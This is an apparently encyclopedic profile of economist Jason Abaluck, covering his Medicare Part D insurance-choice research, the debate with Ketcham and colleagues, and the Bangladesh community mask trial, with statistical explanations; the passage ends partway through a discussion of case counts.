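# Jason Abaluck: Career, Health Economics Research and Path to Writing about AI

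## Training and posts, 2006 to 2026

Jason Abaluck is a professor of economics at the Yale School of Management. He studies the health decisions that patients, insurance buyers and doctors make, including mistaken ones. His research includes work on how older Americans choose drug insurance and a large trial of face masks in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. More recently, he has turned to artificial intelligence (AI) in his research and public comments. In April 2025, he urged all economists on the social network Bluesky to read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in AI (Abaluck, 2025).

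Many economists have opinions on AI, and in July 2026 hundreds of them called for immediate action on its possible effects on the economy, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*. Abaluck's statements draw interest because they overlap with his research. An AI adviser is useful to the extent that people make mistakes that good advice would correct, and Abaluck has measured such mistakes since graduate school. In Nigerian clinics, he and several colleagues have also tested a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. He is a well-informed outsider rather than an expert on how quickly the technology will improve.

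### Education, posts and prizes

Abaluck earned a bachelor's degree in economics, magna cum laude, from Harvard in 2006 and a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011. Abaluck's March 2026 CV lists a National Science Foundation fellowship from 2007 to 2009 and a fellowship in health and ageing from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) from 2009 to 2011. The NBER is a private organisation through which many American economists circulate their work before journals publish it. According to a University of Akron speaker biography, Abaluck stayed at the NBER for a postdoctoral year in 2011–12 and is still a research associate there.

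He joined the Yale School of Management as an assistant professor in 2012, became an associate professor in 2017 and a full professor in 2021. In a January 2024 interview, *Top 10 Clinical Research Achievement Awards Q & A*, he said he became interested in health during graduate school and described economics as a way of weighing costs against benefits. His CV lists four research fields: health, behavioural economics, public economics (the study of taxes and government programmes) and industrial organisation (the study of how firms compete). He has taught Health Care Strategy in the autumn since 2012 and a spring course in public economics, subtitled Policy Design, since 2016.

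In 2017 Abaluck also co-founded Vela, where he is director of analytics. A short biography in The Economics Review describes it as a San Francisco start-up that helps online sellers run their businesses. Vela pools data from many shops to guide, and increasingly automate, each seller's decisions, according to the company's profile on the recruitment site Wellfound, *Vela careers*. By the company's own undated figures, more than 52,000 sellers reached Vela through its links to the marketplaces Etsy and Shopify, and they sold $1.22 billion of goods in a year. Wellfound lists between one and ten employees and names the other founder, Justin Killian, as chief executive.

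Three prizes mark the main stages of the research. The first two came from the foundation of the National Institute for Health Care Management (NIHCM), which gives a yearly award for health policy research. Its list of *Policy Research Award Winners* names Abaluck and the MIT economist Jonathan Gruber as the 2012 winners, for a paper on the choice of drug plans. Jonathan Ketcham and three co-authors won the 2013 award for another paper on the same insurance programme, and Ketcham later published criticism of the 2012 winners.

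In 2017 Abaluck and four co-authors received an honourable mention for a study of medical testing. They estimated that doctors did four times as much harm by giving a certain scan to the wrong patients as by giving too many scans overall. The judges called the paper "creative and provocative", according to the foundation's announcement, *Winners Named in 23rd Annual NIHCM Research and Journalism Awards* (2017). Abaluck's third prize, in 2023, was one of the Clinical Research Forum's ten yearly awards. He shared it with Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak for the Bangladesh mask trial, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action in *Researchers Jason Abaluck and Mushfiq Mobarak Honored for Masks Study*.

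### Telling a mistake from a taste

In research on drug plans, scans and diets, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether someone chose badly or simply wanted something else.

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same presumably likes apples better. Because people have to live with their choices, those choices are better evidence of what they want than what they say. The economist also does not have to decide what is good for the shopper. But if every choice proves a preference, no choice can be a mistake.

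In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler retold a story that shows the problem. Thaler had friends to dinner, most of them economists, and put out a large bowl of cashew nuts with the drinks. The guests ate so steadily that he began to worry about their appetites and hid the bowl in the kitchen. They thanked him. An observer who saw only the eating would have concluded that the guests wanted the cashews and were worse off without them, while one who heard only the thanks would have concluded the opposite. Mounk raised the reply an economist might give, that perhaps the eating was the truer sign of what they wanted. The eating alone cannot settle that. To call it a mistake, an observer has to add an assumption, for instance that people's calmer judgment about their dinner counts for more than what they eat when the bowl is in front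 of them.

In his doctoral thesis, *Information, decision-making and health* (2011), Abaluck compared the choices people make with those they would make if they were "fully informed", and stated the assumption each comparison depends on. Gruber and the economist Michael Greenstone supervised the thesis.

In one essay, Abaluck used people's food choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from the money people accept in return for small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying at work for an extra $900 a year. Together they receive $9 million, and on average one of them dies, so the value is $9 million. People make a similar trade when they give up some expected years of life for food that is cheaper or that they enjoy more. The value Abaluck estimated from these choices was about one tenth as large as the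 estimates from other settings.

That gap may exist because people don't know, or don't take in, how much their diet shortens their lives. Or they may know it well enough but mind losing years that way less than being killed at work. Abaluck's case for the first explanation depends on the assumption that a year of life is worth the same to a person whatever the danger. He acknowledged this assumption and discussed what further evidence might support it.

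The assumption is easier to accept for insurance. A buyer pays for a health plan through a fixed premium and through out-of-pocket costs, the share of each bill that the plan leaves to the patient. Abaluck assumed that a dollar saved on either should be worth the same to the buyer. A plan with a $400 premium and $600 in expected out-of-pocket costs is $100 more expensive than one with a $600 premium and $300 in expected out-of-pocket costs. If the two carry the same risk and give the same service, a buyer who chooses the first seems to have looked at the premium and neglected the out-of-pocket costs.

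One such purchase proves little, because the buyer may have liked the company or had good reason to expect a healthy year. The evidence is stronger when thousands of buyers tend to make the same kind of choice. Abaluck calls a pattern of choices a "choice inconsistency" when it does not fit a person weighing all costs correctly by their own interests. He and Gruber developed the idea in their prize-winning paper on Medicare Part D, the US programme, begun in 2006, in which older people choose among private insurance plans for prescription drugs. They called their method an "adjusted" form of revealed preference. They first set out restrictions that any well-informed buyer's preferences ought to satisfy, such as valuing the two kinds of dollar equally. They then used real purchases to estimate how much weight buyers gave each feature of a plan, and checked those weights against the restrictions.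 Where no restriction applied, as with a plan's customer service ratings, they treated the choices as evidence of taste.

The adjustment does not remove the original difficulty. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (2011), Abaluck and Gruber conceded that "it is always possible to write down preferences that would violate the restrictions". Someone short of cash in January, for example, might sensibly prefer a low premium now and larger bills later. They argued that the restrictions fit the descriptions of risk and money that economists commonly use, so anyone who rejects them should explain what the buyers wanted instead. That seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof, though people could still dispute how strict the test should be. Ketcham and two other economists, Kuminoff and Powers, used a different test in a published comment on the paper, *Choice inconsistencies among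 the elderly* (2016). They checked whether purchases obeyed the basic axioms of consumer theory, assuming full information, and found that 79% of enrolment decisions between 2006 and 2010 did.

Some choices can be called errors if we assume only that people prefer more money to less. *People are bad at choosing health plans*, a 2015 post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, gives the example of people who choose a plan with a lower deductible but pay more in extra premiums than the lower deductible could save them. A deductible is the amount a patient must pay before the insurer pays anything. If the deductible is $500 lower and the premium $600 higher, with everything else equal, the buyer loses at least $100 whether or not they get sick. Most of the decisions Abaluck studies are less clear-cut, and whether they are errors depends on the assumptions used to judge them.

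Correcting buyers' mistakes could leave some of them worse off, because insurers and food companies would change their prices and products in response. The last essay of the thesis derives conditions under which better information still benefits consumers after firms react.

### Trials, observational studies and confidence intervals

Another way to learn how informed people choose is to give some people the information and observe what they do. The economist Jeffrey Kling and colleagues did this with drug plans in a field experiment that Abaluck and Gruber described as the work closest to their own. Kling's team showed patients at one hospital what each available plan would cost, given the medicines they had used the year before. Those patients were more likely to switch plans and to end up with lower costs. The patients who switched because of this information probably had no strong preference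 for their earlier plans.

Abaluck and Gruber's study was observational. They analysed pharmacy records of what people had bought and did not intervene. Such studies can be very large and cover people in their ordinary lives, but they are weakest on questions of cause and effect, because people who do something usually differ from people who do not. In a February 2025 post, Abaluck wrote that mortality rises by 42% in the six months after people start some antibiotic therapy. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to people with infections, which are dangerous, so the rise could appear even if every prescription did good. Economists call this confounding. It can also make a product look better than it is. According to Wellfound, sellers who join Vela increase their revenue by more than 25% on average in the first month, but a seller may well sign up for such a tool when business is already improving.

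Researchers can try to correct for confounding by comparing people of the same age, health and income, but this only accounts for differences that have been measured. A randomised trial also deals with unmeasured differences, because it assigns people or places to a treatment by chance. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, both groups will have roughly equal shares of sick people and careful people. Researchers can then attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment, apart from what chance might produce.

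Trials also have weaknesses. Many are expensive, some would be unethical, and the volunteers may not resemble the patients doctors later treat. Abaluck, Leila Agha and Sachin Shah address this last weakness in a working paper, *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*.

A confidence interval measures the uncertainty in an estimate that comes from chance. It is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and researchers write it in square brackets after the estimate. If a trial has 1,000 people in each group, and 100 fall ill without the treatment and 80 with it, the estimated benefit is 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance. Here it is about 1.3 points, which gives 2.0 [−0.5, 4.5]. The treatment might prevent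 nearly half of the illness or do slight harm, so it would be wrong to report that it "does not work" merely because the interval includes zero. With ten times as many people and the same rates of illness, the result would be 2.0 [1.2, 2.8], which would be hard to reconcile with no effect.

If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% accounts only for error due to chance. A study of ten million antibiotic users would produce a very narrow interval around the rise in deaths, but that interval would still be no guide to what antibiotics do.

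## Research on health insurance choices, 2009 to 2023

### Choosing among more than 40 plans

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, began in 1965 without covering the drugs that patients take at home. Medicare Part D added this coverage in 2006. Private insurers sell Part D plans under contract with the government, and most sell more than one. A typical buyer in Abaluck and Gruber's data could choose among more than 40 plans that covered only drugs.

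Each plan has a premium, a list of the drugs it covers and rules for how much of each bill the buyer pays. In the standard design for 2006, the buyer paid the first $250 of the year's drug costs (the deductible), then a quarter of roughly the next $2,000, and then the full price until total spending reached $5,100. Above that the plan paid 95%. The gap in cover was called the "donut hole". Over 90% of enrollees were in plans that differed from the standard design, for instance by having no deductible or covering some drugs in the donut hole. The best plan for one person could therefore be a poor one for a neighbour who took different medicines. In a survey from 2006, 73% of people over 65 said the benefit was too complicated, and so did 92% of doctors.

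The rules have changed a good deal since then. Enrollees now pay nothing more once their own spending reaches a yearly cap of $2,000 in 2025 and $2,100 in 2026, according to the Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank. The dollar amounts below are from the programme's early years.

### From pharmacy records to a model of choice

Abaluck and Gruber circulated their study as a working paper in 2009 and published it in 2011. Their data came from Wolters Kluwer, a company that passed electronic claims between pharmacies and insurers for almost a third of American prescriptions covered by insurance. The records identified each patient's insurer but not the plan, so Abaluck and Gruber worked out the plan from how much the patient paid. They could do this for about half of 1.53 million people. The final sample had 477,393 people, with an average age of almost 75 and an average of 34 claims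 a year.

They then built a calculator to estimate what each person's prescriptions would have cost under every plan sold in that person's county. They assumed that people would have bought the same drugs under any plan. To measure risk, they took 200 people with similar drug use in 2005 and looked at how widely their 2006 costs would have varied under each plan.

Only 12.2% of people had chosen the plan that turned out cheapest for them. On average, people could have saved 30.9% of their total spending on premiums and drugs. Any extra they paid for protection against a year of high drug costs explains little of this gap. Over 70% could have found a cheaper plan that was no riskier, and the typical saving among such plans was 23.3%.

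The cheaper plans might still have been worse in other ways, such as customer service. To allow for this, Abaluck and Gruber wrote the value of plan j to person i as

uᵢⱼ = β₀πⱼ + β₁μᵢⱼ + β₂σ²ᵢⱼ + λxⱼ + δqⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here π is the premium, μ is the person's expected out-of-pocket cost, and σ² is the variance of that cost, which measures risk. The term x stands for the plan's other financial features, such as its deductible, and q for its quality ratings. The term ε covers everything the researchers could not observe. Each person picks the plan with the highest u. Under a standard assumption about how ε varies, the chance of picking a plan is exp(v) for that plan divided by the sum of exp(v) over all plans, where v is u without ε. The researchers can then search for the weights (β₀, β₁, β₂, λ and δ) that make the observed purchases most likely.

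The equation comes from a textbook account of a careful buyer, who dislikes risk and cares about the money left after paying for insurance and drugs. For such a buyer, β₀ equals β₁, because a dollar spent on insurance counts the same as a dollar spent on drugs. λ is zero, because a deductible matters only through the buyer's own costs and risk, which the equation already includes. β₂ is negative, because the buyer prefers less risk.

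The purchases did not fit any of these restrictions. The estimates below come from the version of the model that compares plans sold by the same insurer in the same state.

| Feature of the plan | Estimated weight | Weight for a consistent buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of premium | −0.52 | Negative |
| $100 of out-of-pocket cost | −0.10 | Same as for the premium |
| $100 of deductible | −0.17 | 0 |
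| Full cover in the donut hole | 1.87 | 0 |
| Variance of costs (in millions) | −0.0005, not distinguishable from 0 | Negative |

Buyers gave premium dollars more than five times as much weight as out-of-pocket dollars. In a hypothetical example, plan A has a premium of $600 and expected out-of-pocket costs of $200, for a total of $800. Plan B has a premium of $300 and expected out-of-pocket costs of $700, for a total of $1,000. A buyer who gives out-of-pocket dollars one fifth of the weight of premium dollars sees A as 600 + 40 = 640 and B as 300 + 140 = 440, and so picks B, which is expected to cost $200 more. Anyone who counts an out-of-pocket dollar as less than 60 cents will make the same choice.

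The model gives probabilities because unobserved tastes also affect choices. The estimated weights imply that about 75% of buyers would choose B if A and B were the only plans and otherwise alike. If buyers instead gave both kinds of dollar the weight they give premiums, about 26% would choose B.

The weight on donut hole cover is also large. It implies that people would pay over $300 a year for the cover on top of whatever it saved them, when the average saving was about $99. They seem to have bought a feature that sounded valuable without working out whether they would use it.

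Buyers know things about their health that the previous year's prescriptions do not reveal, which could produce such results even if they chose well. When Abaluck and Gruber allowed for this, they estimated that people's choices took account of about 60% of the cost differences that the earlier records could not predict. Premiums still weighed more than four times as much as out-of-pocket costs. The finding on risk was less robust, and they put less weight on it.

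The other possibility is that the equation is too simple or the cost data too noisy. To check, they ran the same analysis on simulated buyers who chose perfectly. Even when these buyers were very cautious, the analysis produced a spurious value of only $9 for full donut hole cover. Noise in the simulated data sometimes produced larger errors, but not the consistent pattern seen in the real data.

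Finally, they estimated what the mistakes cost by comparing each person's plan with the best one available. They scored every plan by its premium, expected costs, risk and quality rating, counting a dollar of premium the same as a dollar of expected costs. The average loss was worth about 27% of total costs, a little below the 30.9% in missed savings because the cheapest plans had slightly lower quality ratings. The calculation holds insurers' prices and plans fixed and does not count the time a buyer would need to find the best plan.

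The 2009 working paper concluded that limiting the menu to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have made older people better off. The published paper was more cautious, noting that officials might not be able to identify the good plans and that cutting the menu at random would not help.

### Whether buyers learned

The study covered only the first year of a new and confusing programme, so people might have corrected their mistakes later. *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D* (Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues, 2011; journal publication 2012) followed people from 2006 to 2007. Overspending fell by $298 on average, and 81% of the sample improved. The improvement was largest among those who had overspent most and those who switched plans. Some of the improvement among the worst overspenders would probably have happened without learning, since people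 who do unusually badly one year tend to do less badly the next.

Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, returned to the question with government records for a fifth of all Part D enrollees. Average missed savings were $351 in 2006, $277 in 2007, $308 in 2008 and $373 in 2009. They thus also found an improvement in 2007, but traced it to the loss of a single very cheap plan after 2006, which reduced the savings people could miss. Measured against the second-cheapest plan, missed savings rose every year, from $173 to $314.

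People can save money by switching plans without getting better at choosing. If everyone switches once they are losing $400 a year, and always picks a plan that loses them $300, each switch saves $100 but the choices never improve. To test whether people learned to choose better, Abaluck and Gruber compared experienced people who were choosing a new plan with newcomers, and found little difference in how well they chose. Losses grew mainly because the plans on offer changed and most people did not react.

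The two teams used very different samples. Ketcham and Lucarelli's team had data from one company that managed drug benefits for nine plans in 2006 and 18 in 2007, none of which covered the donut hole. In that sample 54% of people switched plans, compared with about 10% in the national records Abaluck and Gruber used. Abaluck and Gruber suspected that the limited set of plans explained the disagreement, but they could not be sure because they could not reproduce the earlier result. The national records are the better guide to the whole market, but the smaller sample shows that at least some groups of buyers improved quickly.

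Neither dataset shows why people keep the same plan. Abaluck and Gruber assumed that switching drug plans takes little effort, so staying in a bad one is usually a mistake. If they instead assume that keeping the same plan is always sensible, almost all of the estimated loss after 2006 disappears, and it falls below $20 a year in the sample they used for this check.

### The 2016 exchange

The sharper challenge came from the axiom test in the 2016 comment by Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers. The test does not assume a particular equation for what buyers want. A choice fails if another plan is at least as good on every feature considered and better on at least one. 79% of enrolment decisions passed.

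In their published reply, Abaluck and Gruber objected that this standard is too easy to meet. A buyer can pass by giving up thousands of dollars in savings for a very slightly higher quality rating. They argued that the more features the test includes, the fewer choices can fail it. They also compared real choices with random ones. In 2006, among people whose chosen brand offered a plan that was worse on both cost and risk than another of its plans, 38% picked such a plan, while random choice would have produced 46%. By 2010 the actual share had fallen to 23%.

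A choice that fails the axiom test is therefore very hard to defend, but passing is only weak evidence that the buyer chose well. Abaluck and Gruber's model can detect milder and more common errors, but it may classify a choice as an error when the buyer has unusual tastes or the equation is flawed.

Ketcham and his co-authors also estimated how much buyers would need to value a plan's unobserved qualities for their choices to make sense, and found a median of only $47. Abaluck and Gruber replied with the example of a buyer who takes plan A, although plan B is $10 cheaper and slightly safer, and plan C is $300 cheaper and equally safe. A $10 liking for A's brand explains why the buyer passed over B, but not C. By Abaluck and Gruber's measure, the median buyer could have saved $166 without taking on more risk. In *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) responded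 that they had always meant their figure as a lower bound, and that the rival measure can overstate how much a buyer would need to value a plan's unobserved qualities.

In another test, the critics counted how often certain characters appeared in the encrypted codes that identify plans in the government data, and added the counts to the model. No buyer could have cared about these counts, yet they helped to predict choices, and the critics calculated that some appeared to be worth as much to buyers as real features. Abaluck and Gruber replied that the codes were not random and might reflect something real, such as which insurers applied first. They also found that most of the effects were small, with an extra "d" valued at $31, compared with $351 for full donut hole cover. The test does show that the model leaves out things that influence choices. Abaluck and Gruber accepted this but argued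 that the omissions did not distort the weights they cared about.

In their reply, they conceded that a graph in the 2011 paper "clearly overstated the argument". It had shown that people with high drug costs were no more likely than others to buy donut hole cover, but in the complete government data these people were more likely to buy it. Even so, 14.6% of people would have saved money with this cover in 2006, and only 22% of them had it. The other 78% lost $590 on average.

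The disagreement about the size of the mistakes is over how to interpret the unexplained part of people's choices. The original calculation gave no value to an insurer's brand, beyond its quality rating, or to anything else the researchers could not observe. The reply recalculated the 2006 loss under other assumptions.

| What counts as a real benefit, besides cost, risk and quality rating | Loss as a share of total costs |
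|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19.6% |
| Unobserved features of plans | 16.4% |
| Brand | 24.3% |
| Brand and unobserved features | 9.4% |

Counting brand alone makes the loss larger because, in the model, a brand's popularity implies that it is very good. Everyone who bought another brand then appears to have missed out. When unobserved features are counted too, many of those people turn out to have had a reason for their choice.

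Ketcham and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the loss reported in 2011 came from treating unobserved influences as mistakes. They argued that doing so assumes the researcher knows everything a buyer could reasonably care about. Abaluck and Gruber had looked for good reasons to prefer certain brands, including nearby pharmacies, mail-order service and rules requiring approval for some drugs, but none changed the estimated loss much. This makes hidden benefits less likely, though it cannot rule them out. The lowest estimate of the loss, 9.4%, still came to $134 per person.

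In their rejoinder, the critics said that the two sides largely agreed on the facts but interpreted them differently. They recommended adding surveys of what buyers know about the market, since purchases alone cannot show whether a choice reflects a considered preference or ignorance.

### Attention, mortality and shorter menus

Abaluck's next work on the subject, *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), written with the economist Abi Adams-Prassl, tried to infer from people's purchases which plans they had looked at. If buyers compare every option, a one-dollar rise in plan A's price should send as many customers to plan B as a one-dollar rise in B's price would send to A. But if A's customers look around only when A gets worse, a price rise at A sends some of them to B, while they barely notice a price change at B. The size of this imbalance shows how many people are paying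 attention. The method worked in a laboratory experiment where the researchers knew which options people had seen. When they applied it to Part D, they predicted that moving everyone automatically to a cheaper plan, with the right to refuse, would bring almost no benefit on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

*Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans* (2021), which Abaluck wrote with Mauricio Caceres Bravo, Peter Hull and Amanda Starc, studied whether the choice of plan affects the risk of death in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare. Death rates differed widely between plans in the same area, but some plans may attract sicker people. To account for this, the team studied people who had to switch because their plan had closed. After a plan with a high death rate closed, its former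 members tended to join more typical plans and then died at lower rates. If the team was right about how displaced members choose their next plan, the plans themselves caused the differences in death rates. Buyers gave these differences little weight, and the official quality ratings did not predict them. The working-paper version estimated that steering people to better plans could save tens of thousands of lives.

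Abaluck and Gruber returned to the idea of offering fewer plans in *When Less Is More* (2023), using insurance records for employees of Oregon school districts. The typical employee missed out on more than $600 in savings. Efforts to make people choose actively had little effect, and in a randomised trial, an online tool that recommended plans did not noticeably change what they bought. Employees chose better where their district offered fewer plans, mainly because longer menus contained worse plans on average and employees failed to avoid them.

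## The Bangladesh mask trial, 2020 to 2022

### The case for masks in April 2020

In March 2020 a colleague asked Abaluck what he thought of the research on face masks. Abaluck recalled in his January 2024 interview that there was little of it, and that in most studies researchers had asked people to wear masks and later asked whether they had, but had not observed them. If such a study found no benefit, the reason could be that masks did not work or that people had not worn them.

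The World Health Organization (WHO) was then discouraging mask-wearing by the general public, partly because hospitals were short of masks. On 6 April, *The Case for Universal Cloth Mask Adoption* (Abaluck, Chevalier and colleagues, 2020) argued that everyone should wear a cloth mask in public and that governments should increase the supply of medical masks for health workers. Its seven authors, all at Yale, included economists, doctors and the dean of the School of Public Health. They reasoned that masking only the visibly ill was not enough because people without symptoms were also spreading the virus.

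Earlier randomised trials had found no protection for mask-wearers outside high-risk settings, but they were too small to detect even large effects and had not tested whether a mask stops an infected person from infecting others. The team therefore compared countries. In countries where sick people customarily wore masks before the pandemic, such as Japan and South Korea, confirmed cases grew by an average of 10% a day after the first 100, compared with 18% elsewhere. Over eight days, the slower rate roughly doubles the number of cases and the faster rate almost quadruples it. The gap remained when the team allowed for school closures and similar policies. But countries with a mask custom may also test more or shake hands less, and the team called its results "far from the final word".

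The economic argument required much weaker evidence. The team assumed that masks cut transmission by only 10%. Another study had valued the risk of death from the virus at $60,000 for an average American household. In a widely used epidemiological model, 10% less transmission meant about 10% fewer deaths, a benefit worth $6,000 per household, or $3,000 if social distancing had already halved the risk. Even if the model overstated the danger tenfold, the benefit would be $300, far more than a few cloth masks cost. Abaluck and Judith Chevalier also explained the advice in an opinion piece for general readers.

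### Why the team randomised whole villages

That same month, researchers proposed a trial in Bangladesh to GiveWell (2021), an organisation that recommends charities to donors. GiveWell recommended a first grant of $2 million in July 2020 and had released $2.94 million by July 2021. Abaluck led the trial with the Yale economist Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, the environmental health researcher Laura Kwong, and Ashley Styczynski and Stephen Luby, infectious disease specialists at Stanford. Innovations for Poverty Action ran the campaign in the villages. Its partners included the Bangladeshi health ministry, North South University and the local charity Green Voice, according to the research network J-PAL in *The Impact of Mask Distribution and Promotion on Mask Uptake and Covid-19*.

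The team used cluster randomisation, assigning whole villages to the campaign by chance, because giving masks to randomly chosen individuals can show only whether a mask protects its wearer. Masks may do more good by protecting other people, and people may be more willing to wear one when their neighbours do. The team matched 600 villages in pairs by location, population and available COVID-19 case data, then randomly chose one village in each pair for the campaign. These villages were at least two kilometres from the control villages, where people could still choose whether to wear masks.

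This design makes the estimates less precise because neighbours infect one another, so a thousand people in one village provide less information than a thousand people scattered across the country. The study covered 342,183 adults, but the computer scientist Benjamin Recht objected that the effective sample was only 600, the number of villages (Recht (2021), in *effect size*). The usual formula for the effective sample is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people, m the number per village (here about 570) and ρ the correlation between outcomes in the same village. Recht's figure would be correct only if ρ were 1, meaning that everyone in a village had the same outcome. If ρ were 0.01, the effective sample would be about 51,000. The team allowed for the correlation by calculating standard errors at the village level.

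### The campaign and the outcome

The campaign began in each village between November 2020 and January 2021 and lasted eight weeks. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff brought free masks to every household, with a brochure and a video featuring the prime minister and a cricket star. Staff also handed out masks at markets and mosques, imams spoke about them at Friday prayers, and promoters stopped people without masks in public and asked them to put one on.

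Two hundred villages received surgical masks and 100 received cloth ones. The surgical masks filtered out 95% of test particles and cost $0.13 each, while the cloth masks filtered out 37% and cost $0.50.

Observers in plain clothes stood at markets, tea stalls, mosques and main roads and counted people whose mouth and nose were both covered, to avoid relying on people's own accounts. In April 2020, more than 80% of Bangladeshis in a telephone survey had said they wore a mask. In June, observers saw only 26% of people wearing one, including 6% who wore it improperly.

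The main outcome was symptomatic seroprevalence, the share of people who had symptoms like those of COVID-19 and whose blood later contained antibodies against the virus. In the fifth and ninth weeks, staff asked one member of each household about everyone's symptoms. People qualified if they had a fever with a cough, a loss of taste and smell, or any three symptoms from a longer list. Staff then asked them for a blood sample 10 to 12 weeks after the campaign began. Testing only people with symptoms required roughly a tenth as many blood tests as testing everyone, but it missed infections without symptoms. It also relied on people agreeing to give blood. Of the 27,160 people who reported symptoms, 10,790 gave blood, and the laboratory tested 9,512 of the samples.

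### Results

Proper mask-wearing was 13.3% in the control villages and 42.3% in the campaign villages. The share of people with both symptoms and antibodies was 0.76% in the control villages and 0.68% in the campaign villages, a difference of 80 cases per 100,000 people. After adjustment for differences between villages before the campaign, the ratio of the campaign share to the control share was 0.91 [0.82, 1.00], which means 9% fewer cases. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

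These rates leave out people who reported symptoms but gave no blood. If those people had antibodies as often as those who gave blood, the true rates would be about 2.5 times as high. Abaluck and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis under that assumption.

| Group | Ratio without untested people | Ratio with assumed results for untested people |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical masks, all adults | 0.89 [0.78, 1.00] | 0.87 [0.80, 0.95] |
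| Surgical masks, aged 50–59 | 0.77 [0.60, 0.95] | 0.82 [0.69, 0.94] |
| Surgical masks, aged 60 or over | 0.65 [0.45, 0.85] | 0.70 [0.58, 0.82] |
| Cloth masks, all adults | 0.94 [0.78, 1.10] | 0.89 [0.79, 0.99] |
| Cloth masks, aged 60 or over | 1.08 [0.77, 1.40] | 0.79 [0.60, 0.98] |

The right-hand column is more precise because it uses more people, but it is closer to a count of reported symptoms. Everyone without a blood test is assigned the same average chance of having had the virus, so differences between villages among these people can come only from how many reported symptoms.

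The cloth-mask result is consistent with no benefit and with a benefit as large as that of surgical masks. The trial also cannot show that surgical masks work better, because the difference between the two estimates, 0.89 and 0.94, is only about half its standard error. News reports often missed this. The Yale Daily News, for example, reported in 2021 that surgical masks had been more effective than cloth. In a letter on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (Abaluck (2021), in *Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study*), Abaluck denied having made that claim and said only that the evidence for surgical masks was more robust.

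The 35% reduction among people aged 60 or over drew attention because COVID-19 kills mostly older people. Abaluck suggested to the Yale Daily News that older people have fewer contacts, so blocking one route of infection protects them more, or that masks reduce the dose of virus below what it takes to infect them. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial tested neither. The team had planned to analyse each age group with both kinds of mask combined, so the split by both age and mask type went beyond the plan. When researchers divide a sample in many ways, some groups will show large effects by chance. Cloth masks, for instance, seemed to help people in their forties (0.71 [0.46, 0.97]) but not people over 60, unless the team filled in the missing blood tests.

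### Promoting masks and wearing them

The ratio of 0.91 measures the effect of living in a village with the campaign. Most people there still did not wear a mask properly, and some people in the control villages did. The campaign persuaded about 29 more people in every 100 to wear one. In his 2024 interview, Abaluck said that the 10% reduction came from an increase of about 30 percentage points in mask-wearing, and that a larger increase might prevent more infections.

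Researchers can estimate the effect of everyone wearing a mask by dividing the fall in cases by the rise in mask-wearing. In this trial, that is 9.5% divided by 0.288, or about 33%. Abaluck gave this figure in his letter and called it "naïve". The method is a type of instrumental variables analysis, and *Instrumental variables for implementation science* (2023) uses the trial as an example of it. The division also magnifies the uncertainty. Before rounding, the interval around the main result runs from a 0.5% to an 18.5% reduction. Dividing both ends by 0.288 gives a range from about 2% to 64%.

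The calculation assumes that each extra mask-wearer brings the same benefit and that the campaign reduced illness only through masks. The second assumption is doubtful because the campaign also increased physical distancing. The share of people standing at least an arm's length from others rose from 24.1% to 29.2%. This ran counter to critics' warnings that mask-wearers would feel safe and take more risks, but it means that distancing might have prevented some of the cases. Abaluck and colleagues thought masks were the more likely cause, because people did not keep their distance in mosques in either group of villages, and mosques were the most crowded indoor places in the study. They conceded, however, that women rarely go to mosques in rural Bangladesh and yet benefited as much as men.

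### What persuaded people, and where others used the method

The team also tested additions to the basic campaign. Some villages received regular text messages, door signs or a $190 reward for a village project if enough people wore masks. None of these raised mask-wearing further, although most of the policy experts the team polled beforehand had expected texts and incentives to work.

The team's two pilot studies suggest that reminders in person increased mask-wearing, which those experts had also failed to predict. Only the second pilot had promoters in public places, and the team attributed about 19 of the 29 percentage points to them. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the pilots took place at different times and the team did not assign the promoters at random. The effect lasted for at least two weeks after the campaign ended, but three to four months later the gap in mask-wearing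 had shrunk to 10 points.

The method became known as NORM, for no-cost masks, offering information, reinforcement in person and modelling by local leaders. Bangladesh's health directorate asked the team and BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation, to bring it to 81 million people. By the time the paper appeared, they were working in 37 districts. Governments and other organisations in Pakistan, India and Nepal also adopted the method. In September 2021 Abaluck told the Yale Daily News that the goal was to reach around 100 million people within a couple of months.

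Abaluck and colleagues put the cost of the larger programme in Bangladesh at about $1.50 a person, or $10,000 to $52,000 for each life saved. GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets was $9,200. Their range reflects uncertainty about how many Bangladeshis the virus was killing, but not about the effect of masks, since the calculation assumes that deaths would fall in line with the trial's results for each age group.

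### Twenty cases or 105

The team released its data in November 2021, and Recht used them to count cases, which the paper had reported only as rates (Recht (2021), in *mask rct revisited*). There were 1,106 people with symptoms and antibodies in the control villages and 1,086 in the campaign villages, a difference of 20 among more than 340,000 people. Recht also thought a 10% reduction was too small to matter much; the first mRNA COVID-19 vaccines had reduced symptomatic infection by 95% in their trials.

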